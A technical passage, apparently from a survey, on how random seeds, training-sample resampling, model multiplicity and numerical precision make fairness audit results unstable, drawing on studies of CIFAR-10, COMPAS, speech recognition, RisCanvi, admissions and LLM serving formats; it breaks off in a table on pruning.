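Jordan argues that most variation in accuracy between runs reflects how well each run happens to suit the particular test set, rather than how well it would do on new data. In the main experiment, Jordan trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then divided the test photos into two halves. The best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation between runs would be 0.03 points on unlimited new photos.

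For yes-or-no predictions, Jordan derives a simple formula for this noise. If the average error rate is e and the test set has n records, the variance of the measured error rate between runs is about

e / (2n).

The formula assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, so that among the people whom 30% of runs approve, about 30% repay. It also assumes that the runs are equally good on unlimited data.

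Because the formula divides by n, the noise is negligible for a large test set but not for a small group within it. The invented lender's model wrongly classifies 20.4% of the 2,500 people in group A and 21.3% of the 300 in group B. If the formula holds within each group, a new seed would typically move the error rate by 0.6 points in group A and 1.9 points in group B. The gap between the two error rates would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the highest and lowest gaps in 16 runs would typically be 7 points apart. An auditor who tolerates a gap of up to 5 points could pass one run and fail another, even though all the runs would treat the two groups equally well in the long run.

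The argument also applies only to averages. Two networks trained this way give different predictions in roughly as many cases as each gets wrong, so with an error rate of 20%, retraining with a new seed would reverse the decision for about one applicant in five.

Some gaps do differ between runs on new data. Suppose Qian's test set had 10,000 photos of men and 10,000 of women. If the prediction for each photo varied independently between runs, the standard deviation of the demographic parity difference could not exceed 0.7 points. It was 2.9 points for the method with the widest range, so that method's predictions must have shifted for many people of the same gender at once. Ganesh and colleagues tested this more directly. They picked the data orders that gave the smallest and largest gaps on validation data. These orders also gave small and large gaps, respectively, on separate test data,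 whereas the advantage of Jordan's lucky seeds did not carry over to new data.

A seed's results on other properties can also carry over from one test set to another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines certified robustness, which means proof that small changes to an input leave the prediction unchanged. A seed's certified robustness on one test set correlated with its certified robustness on another at 0.96 in one case and 0.46 in a second, compared with 0.03 for accuracy in Jordan's work.

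Jordan found two exceptions to the rule. When a large BERT model was fine-tuned repeatedly, the runs differed in real quality by about 2 points. Runs also differed more when the test data came from a different source than the training data, such as sketches instead of photos. The second exception could matter for fairness, because a small group may be poorly represented in the training data, which would make its data resemble data from a new source.

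### A speech model trained with six seeds

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) tested speech recognition under such a shift in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They fine-tuned a model with six seeds on 460 hours of audiobooks. On other audiobook recordings, the share of words the model got wrong differed by 0.04 percentage points between seeds. On Common Voice, a collection with more varied speakers, it differed by 8.57 points, and the seed with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest here.

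On a third collection, labeled by ethnicity, the error rate for Black speakers differed by up to 4.68 points across the six seeds. The 95% confidence interval from a single run was only 1.76 points wide, because it accounts for sampling error but not for variation between seeds.

The team also tested whether the differences between seeds came from using a small test set. They increased the number of recordings labeled by accent from 2,333 to 8,998 and calculated the ratio of the worst-served accent's error rate to the best-served accent's. The confidence interval for this ratio became nine times narrower, but the ratio's standard deviation between seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22. The particular recordings in the test set therefore don't fully explain the differences between runs. However, the ratio closely followed overall accuracy, so its variation mostly shows that some runs were worse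 at unfamiliar speech in general. For the ethnicity gap, though, measured relative to the overall error rate, 81% of the variance between seeds remained after the team adjusted for accuracy.

All six runs started from the same weights. When dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, was turned off, 78% of the seed's effect on the ethnicity gap remained. That fits Ganesh's finding about data order, although the team did not rule out rounding differences as a cause.

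Changing the random seed sometimes affected the results more than changing a deliberate design choice, how strongly the model compresses audio. With 460 hours of training data, the seed had the larger effect in 23 of 30 combinations of group and measure. With 960 hours of more varied speech, it had the larger effect in only 6. Training for three epochs instead of one did not reduce the seed's relative effect.

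### Twenty seeds that changed almost nothing

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, September 2026) found that the seed had almost no effect. The study examined a system that predicts which students at an Ontario college will complete their program, so that advisers can contact the others. The researchers applied a post-processing fairness method with 20 seeds and measured the results on 42,138 students. Changing the seed did not change the results for any gender or residency group. Among age groups, the results changed only for the 778 students of unknown age, whose false positive rate moved by at most half a point.

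Changing the seed could have very little effect because the team trained the prediction model once and reran only the correction step, which uses a logistic regression. Logistic regression with standard settings has a single best solution, so every seed leads to nearly the same weights, whereas training a neural network can end in many different solutions. For gender, the correction changed no predictions, so its effect could hardly vary between seeds.

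For residency, the correction changed 706 predictions in every run, all for international students. The team's version of the method treated them as disadvantaged because they were the smaller group. But the model already predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic students. The correction raised the first figure to 95.6%, which widened the gap. When McConvey and colleagues instead set the method to help the group with the lower rate of predicted success, it changed no predictions. The 20 runs used different seeds but the same rule for choosing the disadvantaged group, so comparing them could not reveal the rule's effect.

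### How many runs a comparison needs

A researcher who compares two fairness methods needs enough runs to distinguish a real difference from the variation between seeds. If both methods have a standard deviation of σ between runs, the number of runs per method needed to detect a difference of d four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

n = 15.7 × σ² / d².

| Difference to detect | Runs per method if σ = 1 point | Runs per method if σ = 3 points |
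|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 | 6 |
| 2 points | 4 | 36 |
| 1 point | 16 | 142 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula is too optimistic when it gives very small numbers of runs, since nobody can estimate σ from one run. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests a pilot of about ten seeds. Even then, the true σ could be 1.8 times the estimate, which would more than triple the number of runs needed. Ginjala and colleagues had six seeds. Their estimates of the runs needed range from one to 94, and they describe these as accurate only to an order of magnitude. They calculate that the ethnicity gaps in two single runs of their speech model must differ by more than 0.30 times the overall error rate to exceed the variation between seeds.

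Pairing runs can reduce the number needed to compare two methods. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends giving both methods the same seed and data split in each pair of runs, then analyzing the differences within pairs. If the two methods' results have a correlation of 0.75 across seeds, pairing halves the standard deviation of the difference, so a quarter as many runs are enough. Pairing doesn't help if the seed affects the two methods in unrelated ways.

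Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) warn in *How Many Random Seeds?* that common statistical tests can misstate the risk of error when the results violate their assumptions. Qian and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks and does not require a bell-shaped distribution, and Levene's test, which compares how much two sets of results vary. Levene's test showed a problem that averages hide: in 36 of the 103 comparisons where a fairness method reduced bias, it also made the bias vary more between runs.

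Training with more seeds does not make up for a small test set, so Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap, which accounts for uncertainty from both the seeds and the test data. It draws a random sample of the trained models and another of the test records, with repeats allowed in both, and calculates the average result. Repeating this many times gives a range for how the training procedure would do with other seeds and other people.

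An auditor checking one deployed model needs to measure that model's fairness gap rather than the average over retrained versions, because applicants face only the deployed model. Since the gap varies between training runs, the developer can train several models before deployment and keep the fairest, as Qian and colleagues suggest. The developer then has to measure the chosen model's gap again on separate test data, as after a hyperparameter search.

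## Individuals whose outcome depends on the training sample

Changing the seed doesn't change the training data, but chance also affects which people are in those data. If a court's records had covered other defendants, the developer would have trained a different model. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters for each person by resampling the training data many times, training the same type of model on each version, and counting how often the models agreed about that person.

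### Counting agreement among 101 models

The team first set aside 20% to 30% of each dataset for testing. It then drew 101 bootstrap samples from the remaining records. Each sample was the same size as the set it was drawn from but could include a record more than once, so it left out about 37% of those records. The team trained a model on each sample with the same hyperparameters and had all 101 models predict the outcome for the same people in the test set. It repeated the procedure for five or ten splits of the data.

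The votes determine a person's self-consistency, the chance that two randomly picked models agree. Suppose B₀ of the B models predict 0 and B₁ predict 1. There are B(B − 1) ways to pick a first and a second model. In B₀B₁ of them the first model predicts 0 and the second predicts 1, and in another B₀B₁ it is the other way round. All other pairs agree, so

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

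With 101 models there are 10,100 ordered pairs.

| Votes | Ordered pairs that disagree | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 101 to 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 95 to 6 | 1,140 | 0.89 |
| 87 to 14 | 2,436 | 0.76 |
| 60 to 41 | 4,920 | 0.51 |
| 51 to 50 | 5,100 | 0.50 |

The scale runs from about 0.5 to 1 and is easy to misread. If the models vote 60 to 41 on a person, two models picked at random agree about that person hardly more often than two coin tosses would. A score of 0.7 requires a majority of about 82%. Even a high score doesn't measure whether the prediction is right, because the formula doesn't use the person's actual outcome.

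### How many predictions were close to a coin toss

For random forests on the COMPAS data, about half of the defendants scored below 0.7, and nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5. The two racial groups had almost identical distributions of scores.

On the older Adult data, most people scored above 0.9, but men received more arbitrary predictions than women. Cooper and colleagues compared the shares of men and women who fell below each possible score. These shares differed by 12.7 percentage points on average, compared with 0.7 points between the racial groups in COMPAS. A likely reason is that few women in Adult have a high income, so most women are far from the decision threshold and a change in the training sample rarely moves them across it.

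The type of model mattered at least as much as the dataset. The table shows the share of people with a self-consistency below 0.75. Ranges run from the group with the lower share to the group with the higher one.

| Dataset | Records | Logistic regression | Random forest | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,167 | 22–23% | 54% | 62–64% |
| Taiwan Credit (card defaults) | 30,000 | 2–3% | 24–28% | 57–60% |
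| Adult | 30,162 | 2–4% | 11–28% | 18–38% |
| Folktables income, California | 195,665 | 1% | 32–35% | 49–51% |

With almost 200,000 records, logistic regression gave nearly everyone a stable prediction, while decision trees still gave unstable ones to half the population. On COMPAS, the random forests fitted the training data far more closely than the regression did (accuracy in the mid-90s compared with the low 70s, in percent), and a model that fits its sample so closely changes when the sample does. The regression also made fewer mistakes on the COMPAS test data (33% compared with 36–37%), so a developer could have removed much of the arbitrariness without losing accuracy by choosing the simpler model.

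Cooper and colleagues suspected that small datasets caused the unstable results, so they also prepared US mortgage records, which lenders must disclose by law. They used the 2017 applications from New York (244,107 records) and Texas (576,978) to predict whether the lender approved the loan. Random forests trained on the New York data still gave many applicants unstable predictions. The instability affected Hispanic and non-Hispanic applicants about equally.

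### An ensemble that abstains

An established way to stabilize predictions is bagging, in which many models trained on bootstrap samples decide by majority vote. Bagging turns a vote of 51 to 50 into a firm answer, although two more models could have reversed it. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the ensemble abstain:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the training data and train a model on it.
2. Repeat until there are 101 models.
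3. Collect the 101 predictions for a new person and calculate the self-consistency.
4. If it is at least 0.75, which takes a vote of 87 to 14 or clearer, return the majority's prediction.
5. Otherwise abstain, and leave the case to some other procedure.

They call this simple ensembling. In super ensembling, each of the 101 voters is a bagged group of models, with 51 models per group on COMPAS and Adult. The predictions of these groups vary less than those of single models, so the ensemble abstains less often. The table shows results for random forests. The ensembles' error rates cover only the people for whom they did not abstain.

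| Group | Simple: abstained | Super: abstained | Error, single models | Error, simple | Error, super |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, non-white | 53.9% | 10.6% | 36.9% | 23.3% | 32.3% |
| COMPAS, white | 53.6% | 10.8% | 35.9% | 23.9% | 30.2% |
| Adult, women | 11.2% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 4.2% | 6.6% |
| Adult, men | 28.4% | 5.4% | 21.2% | 10.7% | 17.3% |

The ensemble abstains on the cases that are hard to predict. On the Adult dataset, predictions for the people whom the simple ensemble left undecided would have been wrong almost 40% of the time.

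Super ensembling makes the answer more stable without adding evidence about the person. Suppose 60% of single models predict that a defendant will reoffend, giving a self-consistency of 0.52. If the votes within each group of 51 models were independent, about 93% of the groups would predict reoffending by majority vote. The self-consistency of the groups would be about 0.87, and the ensemble would issue a decision. In practice the votes within a group are correlated, which weakens the effect, but some of the drop in abstentions from 54% to 11% must come from such cases.

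### Whether the benchmarks are close to fair

Cooper and colleagues claim that most benchmark datasets are "close-to-fair" once researchers account for arbitrariness, even without a fairness method. They found differences of only a few points between groups in all but two tasks, one of them Adult. With logistic regression on COMPAS, for example, the two ensembles had gaps in false positives of 3.0 and 1.8 points. They suggest that other studies reported larger gaps because those studies examined only a handful of models, each with its own accidental disparities.

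That explanation is partly right, since the experiments with random seeds showed that one model is a poor guide to a training procedure. But averaging can hide gaps as well as noise. If half of the models disadvantage one group by 6 points and the other half disadvantage the other group by 6 points, the average gap is zero, even though every applicant faces a model with a 6-point gap. The team's baseline is such an average, and the paper acknowledges that no single model necessarily achieves it.

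A more serious problem with the measure is that the paper's tables give each kind of mistake as a share of the whole group. For non-white defendants in COMPAS, they list a false positive rate of 18.0%, a false negative rate of 19.0% and an overall error rate of 36.9% for single random forests. With the usual definitions, the overall error rate would lie between the other two, because it is a weighted average of the false positive rate among people who did not reoffend and the false negative rate among people who did. In the tables it is the sum of the two, apart from rounding.

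The table shows the usual error rates, calculated from the published figures. For example, of every 100 non-white defendants, the models flagged 48 as future reoffenders, 18 of them wrongly, and missed another 19 who did reoffend. So 49 reoffended and 51 did not, and the false positive rate was 18/51, or 35%. The published gaps list false positives first, then false negatives.

| Random forests on COMPAS | Published gaps (points) | False positive rate: non-white / white | False negative rate: non-white / white |
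|---|---|---|---|
| Single models | 2.0; 0.9 | 35% / 26% | 39% / 51% |
| Simple ensemble | 3.2; 3.7 | 20% / 10% | 27% / 54% |
| Super ensemble | 4.5; 2.4 | 30% / 17% | 34% / 51% |

These models are far from fair by the usual measures, and abstaining did not make them fairer. After simple ensembling, non-white defendants who did not reoffend were twice as likely as white ones to be wrongly flagged. The gap in false negative rates grew from 12 to 27 percentage points. The gap in the share of people flagged, which needs no recalculation, was 13.0 points for single models and 24.3 points for the simple ensemble.

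On the Adult dataset, the choice of denominator reverses which sex the models appear to treat better. The published false negative figures are lower for women (5.3%) than for men (11.6%), but they are shares of everyone in each group, and a smaller share of women in these data have high incomes. Among people with high incomes, single random forests missed about 46% of the women and 37% of the men.

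In the paper's main results for the New York mortgages, single models had false negative rates of 10.1% for Hispanic applicants and 9.4% for other applicants. These rates fell to 3.3% and 2.2% with the simple ensemble, and to 8.0% and 5.8% with the super ensemble. Ensembling helped Hispanic applicants less, so their false negative rate went from 7% higher than that of other applicants to 50% higher with the simple ensemble and 38% higher with the super ensemble.

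Abstention also takes people out of the comparison. A decision tree ensemble on German Credit abstained for 65% of both men and women, then rated 98% of the remaining men and over 99% of the remaining women a good risk, which left little room for a gap. The applicants without a prediction still need a decision, and the gap can reappear there. If the ensemble decides half of each group's cases with no gap and loan officers decide the other half with a gap of 20 points, the lender's overall gap is 10 points. Cooper and colleagues consider it arguably better to abstain unevenly than to make worse and more arbitrary predictions for one group, but they did not test how the remaining cases would be decided. Uneven abstention was rare in their experiments. The main example was Adult, where the simple ensemble abstained for 28% of men and 11% of women.

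Stable predictions can also be wrong. On COMPAS, the simple ensemble issued a prediction only when at least 87 of 101 models agreed, and 23% to 24% of those predictions were wrong. This doesn't weaken the finding about arbitrariness, because self-consistency doesn't depend on how errors are counted.

### Ambiguity, discrepancy and a prison system with little disagreement

Marx and colleagues measure disagreement differently. They start with a baseline model and a set of competitors that are about as accurate.

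- Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose prediction changes if the developer replaces the baseline with a single competitor.
- Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competitor contradicts the baseline.

Suppose a baseline model approves ten applicants, one competing model would refuse the first two, and another would refuse the next three. Discrepancy is 30% and ambiguity is 50%. Average self-consistency is 67%, because the three pairs of models disagree about 20%, 30% and 50% of the applicants. In the COMPAS results in the first section, discrepancy was over 17% and ambiguity was 44%. A single model that disagrees with the baseline is enough to make a person's case ambiguous, so ambiguity can rise but not fall as researchers find more models, whereas a rare disagreement has little effect on self-consistency.

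Disagreement can be much lower than on COMPAS. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will return on a new sentence within five years. With researchers at the Catalan justice department, they wrote a program that uses the legal rules on reoffending to label the outcomes of 17,542 releases. They then built simple scoring systems that add up whole-number points for 43 features of a prisoner. Starting from ten of these, they searched for others with almost the same accuracy and small gaps in error rates by age, sex and nationality, and collected 78 models.

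Two models picked at random from this pool agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the people released in 2019. The models' point values differed widely, so they used different rules to make the same predictions.

To judge whether 91% is high, Singh and Castillo worked out the lowest possible agreement. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r(K − r) pairs disagree about that person. The total is largest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over people. With K models and an average error rate of e, agreement is then at least about

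1 − 2e(1 − e) × K/(K − 1).

For 78 models with an error rate of 35%, about the same as the original scoring systems had on the test data, the minimum is 54%. The observed figure is far higher because the models mostly made the same mistakes. Their predictions differed mainly for people close to the threshold.

This doesn't contradict the COMPAS results, because all 78 models came from the same training data, and the search admitted only models with small group gaps in which worse circumstances never lower the predicted risk. Resampling the data might have produced more disagreement. The average also makes the predictions look more consistent than they were for many prisoners. By Marx and colleagues' measure of ambiguity, the prediction for about 30% of prisoners still depended on which model in the pool the developer picked.

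For those prisoners, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest score from any of the 78 models, on the legal principle that doubt should favor the defendant. The table shows results for the 2019 releases. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for people who reoffended and the accuracy for those who did not.

| Method | False positive rate | False negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
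| RisCanvi as now used | 5.2% | 84.3% | 55.3% |
| New scoring system | 43.0% | 17.0% | 70.0% |
| Lowest of 78 scores | 27.8% | 31.1% | 70.6% |

The rule lowers false alarms by a third and nearly doubles the share of reoffenders that the system misses. Some of its success may have little to do with multiplicity. About 55% of the training records were of people who reoffended, compared with 29% of the test records, partly because the researchers could not yet confirm who had stayed out of prison after the more recent releases. Models trained on such data tend to overestimate risk, so almost any rule that lowers scores would help. A prisoner's result can also depend on how many models the developer chooses to train, since adding a model can lower a person's minimum score but never raise it.

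### How many models a review system needs

Training 101 models, or 101 groups of 51, takes little compute for small tables but a lot for large neural networks. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) tested how well smaller ensembles work. They use "auditing" to mean deciding which individual predictions a human expert should check, not a fairness audit.

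Their consistency score is the distance between the ensemble's average probability and one half, minus the average amount by which the models' probabilities change when small random shifts are added to the input. If the average probability is 0.80 and the shifts change it by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. Cases that score below a chosen threshold go to the expert. Unlike a count of votes, the score distinguishes a model that gives a probability of 51% from one that gives 99%.

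The researchers fine-tuned language models with many seeds, kept 100 whose error was within 3 percentage points of the best, and drew 500 random ensembles of each size. In a task where BERT models judged whether two sentences mean the same thing, the review step missed about 40% of the wrong predictions with a single model, about 25% with three models, and about 15% with all 100. Ensembles of ten models achieved most of this improvement.

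Ten models may therefore be enough to make the choice of cases for review fairly stable. The remaining 15% are mostly mistakes that the models share, which a larger ensemble cannot reveal. The results also depend on staff time, because the researchers set the threshold so that experts could review a share of all cases up to the ensemble's error rate plus 15 percentage points, or roughly a third in this task. They assumed that the expert is always right, and they did not compare demographic groups.

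### When a person makes the final decision

Research on officials who use risk scores does not show that human review generally helps or hurts. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) review two cases with opposite results. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reduced the racial gap in the cases they chose to investigate from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. Judges in Kentucky overrode a recommended default to set harsher bail terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

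Lee and colleagues then ran a field experiment at a selective US university to test whether arbitrary differences between models affect the final decision. The university received 19,545 applications in the regular round of its 2021–22 admissions cycle. The team trained two models of the same type to predict admission, one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. On a common measure of how well a model ranks applicants, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the models scored 86.9 and 87.8 on one validation set and 80.9 and 82.0 on another.

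The two models each placed every applicant in one of ten score bands, and the bands differed for 73.2% of applicants. The researchers randomly selected which model's score the admissions officers saw next to each application, and the officers did not know which model it came from. Chance alone therefore determined whether the officers saw the higher or the lower score for the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed. This design avoids an ethical obstacle because neither model was known to be worse.

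Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33 (p = 0.21). The effect followed no consistent pattern when the models disagreed more widely. For instance, when the scores were five bands apart, the estimated effect was +3.8 points if the first model gave the higher score and −4.7 points if the second did.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points, which is wide given that only about 4% of these applicants were admitted. An effect at the upper end would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter, so the experiment rules out a large influence but not a modest one.

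The result also doesn't show that the officers used the scores and corrected for their flaws. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, but both models were trained to predict the university's past decisions, so that pattern would appear even if nobody looked at the scores. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and no score automatically advanced or eliminated an applicant. Officials elsewhere do respond to scores. The same review notes that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores. When a lender approves loans automatically, nobody can choose to ignore an arbitrary score.

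### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone

Cooper and colleagues consider predictions that amount to a coin toss unfair in themselves and a threat to the legitimacy of automated decisions. Creel and Hellman disagree in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), objecting to arbitrary decisions only when they exclude people on a large scale. In their view, a private employer who rejects someone for a poor reason, or for none, may be foolish but does not generally owe applicants a non-arbitrary decision.

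Suppose 60% of equally good models would approve the taxi driver's loan. If ten lenders all use the same one of these models, the driver has a 40% chance of being refused by all ten. If each lender trains its own model and the results are independent, that chance falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. Each refusal is just as arbitrary, but the driver almost certainly gets a loan. Creel and Hellman suggest adding randomness so that the same people are not refused by every lender.

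Jain, Creel and Wilson argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) that when there are too few places or loans for everyone with a claim to one, fairness often requires a lottery. A strict ranking gives nothing to people just below the cutoff, even when the difference between them and the people above it is small or uncertain. A lottery gives each person with a claim a real chance, and it can give better chances to people with stronger claims.

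Training a single model is in a sense a lottery with one draw, which settles every case for as long as the model is in use. Picking one of 101 models at random for each application would instead give a person whom 60 of the models favor a 59% chance of a favorable decision each time they apply. The argument for such a lottery depends on scarcity. A prison service can rate any number of people as low risk, so it doesn't need to draw lots between them. Singh and Castillo add that the people affected often dislike randomized decisions, and in their tests picking a model at random for each prisoner gave lower balanced accuracy than using the lowest score. A lottery among models also would not help an applicant whom all 101 models wrongly reject.

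## Running a fixed model in different numerical precision

A single trained model can give the same person different decisions when it runs on different hardware or software, because these can round numbers differently. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) measured how much this affects a fairness audit. They varied how the computer ran the model while keeping the trained model, the records, the threshold and the audit code fixed.

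### How rounding moves a score across a threshold

A computer stores a number as a fraction multiplied by a power of two. A format with more bits for the fraction can store values that are closer together.

| Format | Fraction bits | Distance between neighboring values from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000006 |
| TF32 | 10 | 0.0005 |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.004 |
| FP8 (common version) | 3 | 0.06 |

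Suppose a lender approves scores of at least 0.60, and exact arithmetic gives an applicant 0.5998. Between 0.5 and 1, BF16 can store only multiples of 1/256, so it rounds the score to 154/256, or about 0.6016, and the lender approves the loan. TF32 would round the score to about 0.5996, and the lender would refuse the loan.

Call the exact score s, the threshold t and the rounding error δ. A decision can change only if

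|s − t| ≤ |δ|.

The error also has to point towards the threshold, as these BF16 examples show.

| Exact score | Distance from 0.60 | Score in BF16 | Error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5998 | 0.0002 | 0.6016 | +0.0018 | Changes to approval |
| 0.5990 | 0.0010 | 0.5977 | −0.0013 | Still a refusal |
| 0.5900 | 0.0100 | 0.5898 | −0.0002 | Still a refusal |

The examples round only the final score. A real model also rounds its inputs and many intermediate results, so the error in the score depends on the whole calculation.

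The number of decisions that change in a group depends on the size and direction of the errors and on how many members score near the threshold. One Apple chip cuts off extra digits by default instead of rounding to the nearest value. When a small neural network that predicts employment ran on this chip, 31 of its decisions changed, all from "not employed" to "employed". The changes affected 27 of the 38 men just below the threshold but only 4 of the 33 women, partly because the men's scores rose more on average.

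### Changing only the arithmetic

Zhang and Chu used California census records (to predict income and employment), California mortgage applications, and the diabetes records from the first section. They tested three types of model for tabular data and two language models, which read each record as text and answered a question about it. In their first set of tests, they kept every stored weight the same and changed only how the computer multiplied and added.

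A language model with 4 billion weights made the same 204,204 decisions with strict FP32 arithmetic as with the more precise FP64, on three different GPUs. Repeated runs also gave the same decisions, so any changes under other settings came from those settings, not random variation.

TF32 speeds up matrix multiplication by rounding the numbers that go into it. Some widely used software turns it on by default on recent NVIDIA GPUs, so a developer may use it without having chosen it. It changed 41 of the model's decisions on one GPU and 39 on another. Of the 58 decisions that changed on at least one GPU, only 22 (38%) changed on both. If the changes had fallen at random among people equally close to the threshold, about 14 would have been shared. Most of the excess over chance came from the mortgage data.

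These counts are low partly because the threshold was poorly placed. In the employment task, the model selected only 0.09% of people, although 45% had a job, which left few people near the threshold. Zhang and Chu later chose a threshold that selected about 46%. With that threshold, TF32 changed 122 and 135 employment decisions on the two GPUs, up from 2 and 3.

None of the audit verdicts changed in the tests the team had specified in advance. These verdicts covered whether gaps stayed within a tolerance of 0.05, whether gaps were statistically significant, whether models met the four-fifths rule, and how models ranked. One verdict changed when the team weighted the census records to represent California's population. The gap in selection rates between men and women on the income task was 0.04999, just inside the tolerance, and TF32 raised it to 0.0501 on one GPU and 0.0503 on the other.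 The gap's standard error was 0.006, much larger than either increase, so the verdict changed more because of the hard cutoff than because of a difference in how the model treated women.

Retraining the small neural network with a new random seed had a much larger effect than changing the arithmetic. Retraining changed between 3.4% and 8.0% of the network's decisions on each dataset and 6 of 60 verdicts. Changing only the arithmetic affected at most 31 of its decisions per dataset.

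### Serving a model in reduced precision

The second set of tests used configurations that companies run to save memory and computing time. These configurations can round the stored weights and change the software as well as the arithmetic, so the tests measure the combined effect of those changes. The table shows results for the 4-billion-weight model on one type of GPU.

| Configuration | What differs from FP64 | Decisions changed | Cost per million decisions |
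|---|---|---|---|
| Strict FP32 | Arithmetic only | 0 | $42.49 |
| TF32 | Arithmetic only | 41 | $9.81 |
| BF16 | Deployment configuration | 586 | $5.63 |
| FP8, served with vLLM | Deployment configuration | 3,654 | $12.40 |

vLLM is a program for running language models. The costs reflect the software settings as well as the number format, which is why FP8 is not the cheapest here.

The clearest change in a fairness verdict came from Mistral Small 3.2, a language model with 24 billion weights, which predicted whether each of 20,000 people had a job. The table compares its gaps between men and women. In the last two columns, each configuration selects the 8,948 people it scores highest.

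| Configuration | Selected | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference | Demographic parity, same number selected | Equalized odds, same number selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict FP32 | 44.7% | 0.0567 | 0.0515 | 0.0567 | 0.0515 |
| BF16, vLLM | 46.1% | 0.0516 | 0.0464 | 0.0581 | 0.0513 |
| FP8, vLLM | 54.4% | 0.0417 | 0.0394 | 0.0541 | 0.0481 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the model failed both fairness tests in strict FP32 and passed both in FP8. Zhang and Chu do not call FP8 fairer, because it raised 84% of the scores while the threshold stayed the same, which had much the same effect as lowering the threshold. The selection rate rose by about 10 percentage points for women and 9 for men. When the FP8 model was limited to selecting as many people as the strict FP32 model, it failed demographic parity, and only 0.3 points of the original 1.5-point reduction in the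 selection-rate gap remained.

Sampling error also makes the pass-or-fail verdicts uncertain. In strict FP32, the 95% interval was 0.043 to 0.070 for the demographic parity difference and 0.033 to 0.070 for the equalized odds difference, so both intervals contained the tolerance. At the original threshold, the fall in the demographic parity difference was larger than sampling error would explain, but the fall in the equalized odds difference was not. With survey weights, the model already passed equalized odds in strict FP32, and neither fall was clearly different from zero.

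Only one of the two changed verdicts was due to the number format. Switching to vLLM while keeping BF16 lowered the equalized odds difference from 0.0520 to 0.0464, which was enough to pass. Switching from BF16 to FP8 then brought the demographic parity difference below the tolerance.

For the smaller language model and two of the models for tabular data, deployment configurations changed 6 of the 17 pass-fail verdicts whose sampling interval contained the tolerance, and none of the other 43. But auditors cannot assume that a wide margin protects a verdict, because a configuration can move a metric outside its sampling interval. At the later employment threshold, FP8 reduced the smaller model's equalized odds difference from 0.074 (interval 0.065 to 0.081) to 0.046 and changed 10,214 of 75,763 decisions, or 13%. No configuration changed a four-fifths verdict.

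### The audit stability protocol

A company could pass an audit by picking a favorable configuration, or pass in one configuration and deploy another. Zhang and Chu propose a protocol to detect this. They call the full set of arithmetic settings an execution contract.

1. Before scoring anyone, the auditor lists the contracts to test, along with the groups, survey weights and statistical tests. The list includes the deployed configuration, strict FP32 and an FP64 reference. For very large models, strict FP32 can be the reference if the auditor checks it against FP64 on a sample.
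2. The auditor records the settings of each run and checks the arithmetic with a small test calculation.
3. The auditor scores the same records twice under every contract.
4. For each contract, the auditor counts the changed decisions. For each fairness measure, the auditor reports the lowest and highest result across all runs, called the stability interval.
5. A verdict is numerically robust if every run gives the same one, and contract-dependent otherwise. The auditor separately reports whether sampling error leaves it open.
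6. If a verdict is contract-dependent, the auditor bases it on the deployed configuration or narrows the list of permitted ones, and says which.

In the Mistral audit, demographic parity ranged from 0.0567 to 0.0568 across strict FP32 and TF32, so the model failed under both. Adding the deployment configurations extended the range down to 0.0417, and the verdict then depended on which numerical configurations the audit allowed.

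Computing cost is a small obstacle at this scale. Strict FP32 took 22.5 times as much GPU time as BF16 for the 24-billion-weight model, but at the study's prices, scoring 20,000 people once would cost about $8. Verifying a model's settings is harder, because an outside auditor currently cannot check them if a vendor hosts the model. Even Zhang and Chu do not fully meet their own standard, because their records omit the version of the matrix-multiplication library for every run. The stability interval also covers only the configurations on the auditor's list.

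### Pruning removes weights

Other studies compress a network into a different, smaller model. One method, pruning, sets a share of the network's weights to zero, usually the smallest ones. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to recognize blond hair in the CelebA photos. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but raised the false positive rate by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for everyone else.

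These are relative increases from very different starting points. The table converts them into error rates, using the dataset's own labels.

| Group | False positive rate: before → after | False negative rate: before → after |
|---|---|---|
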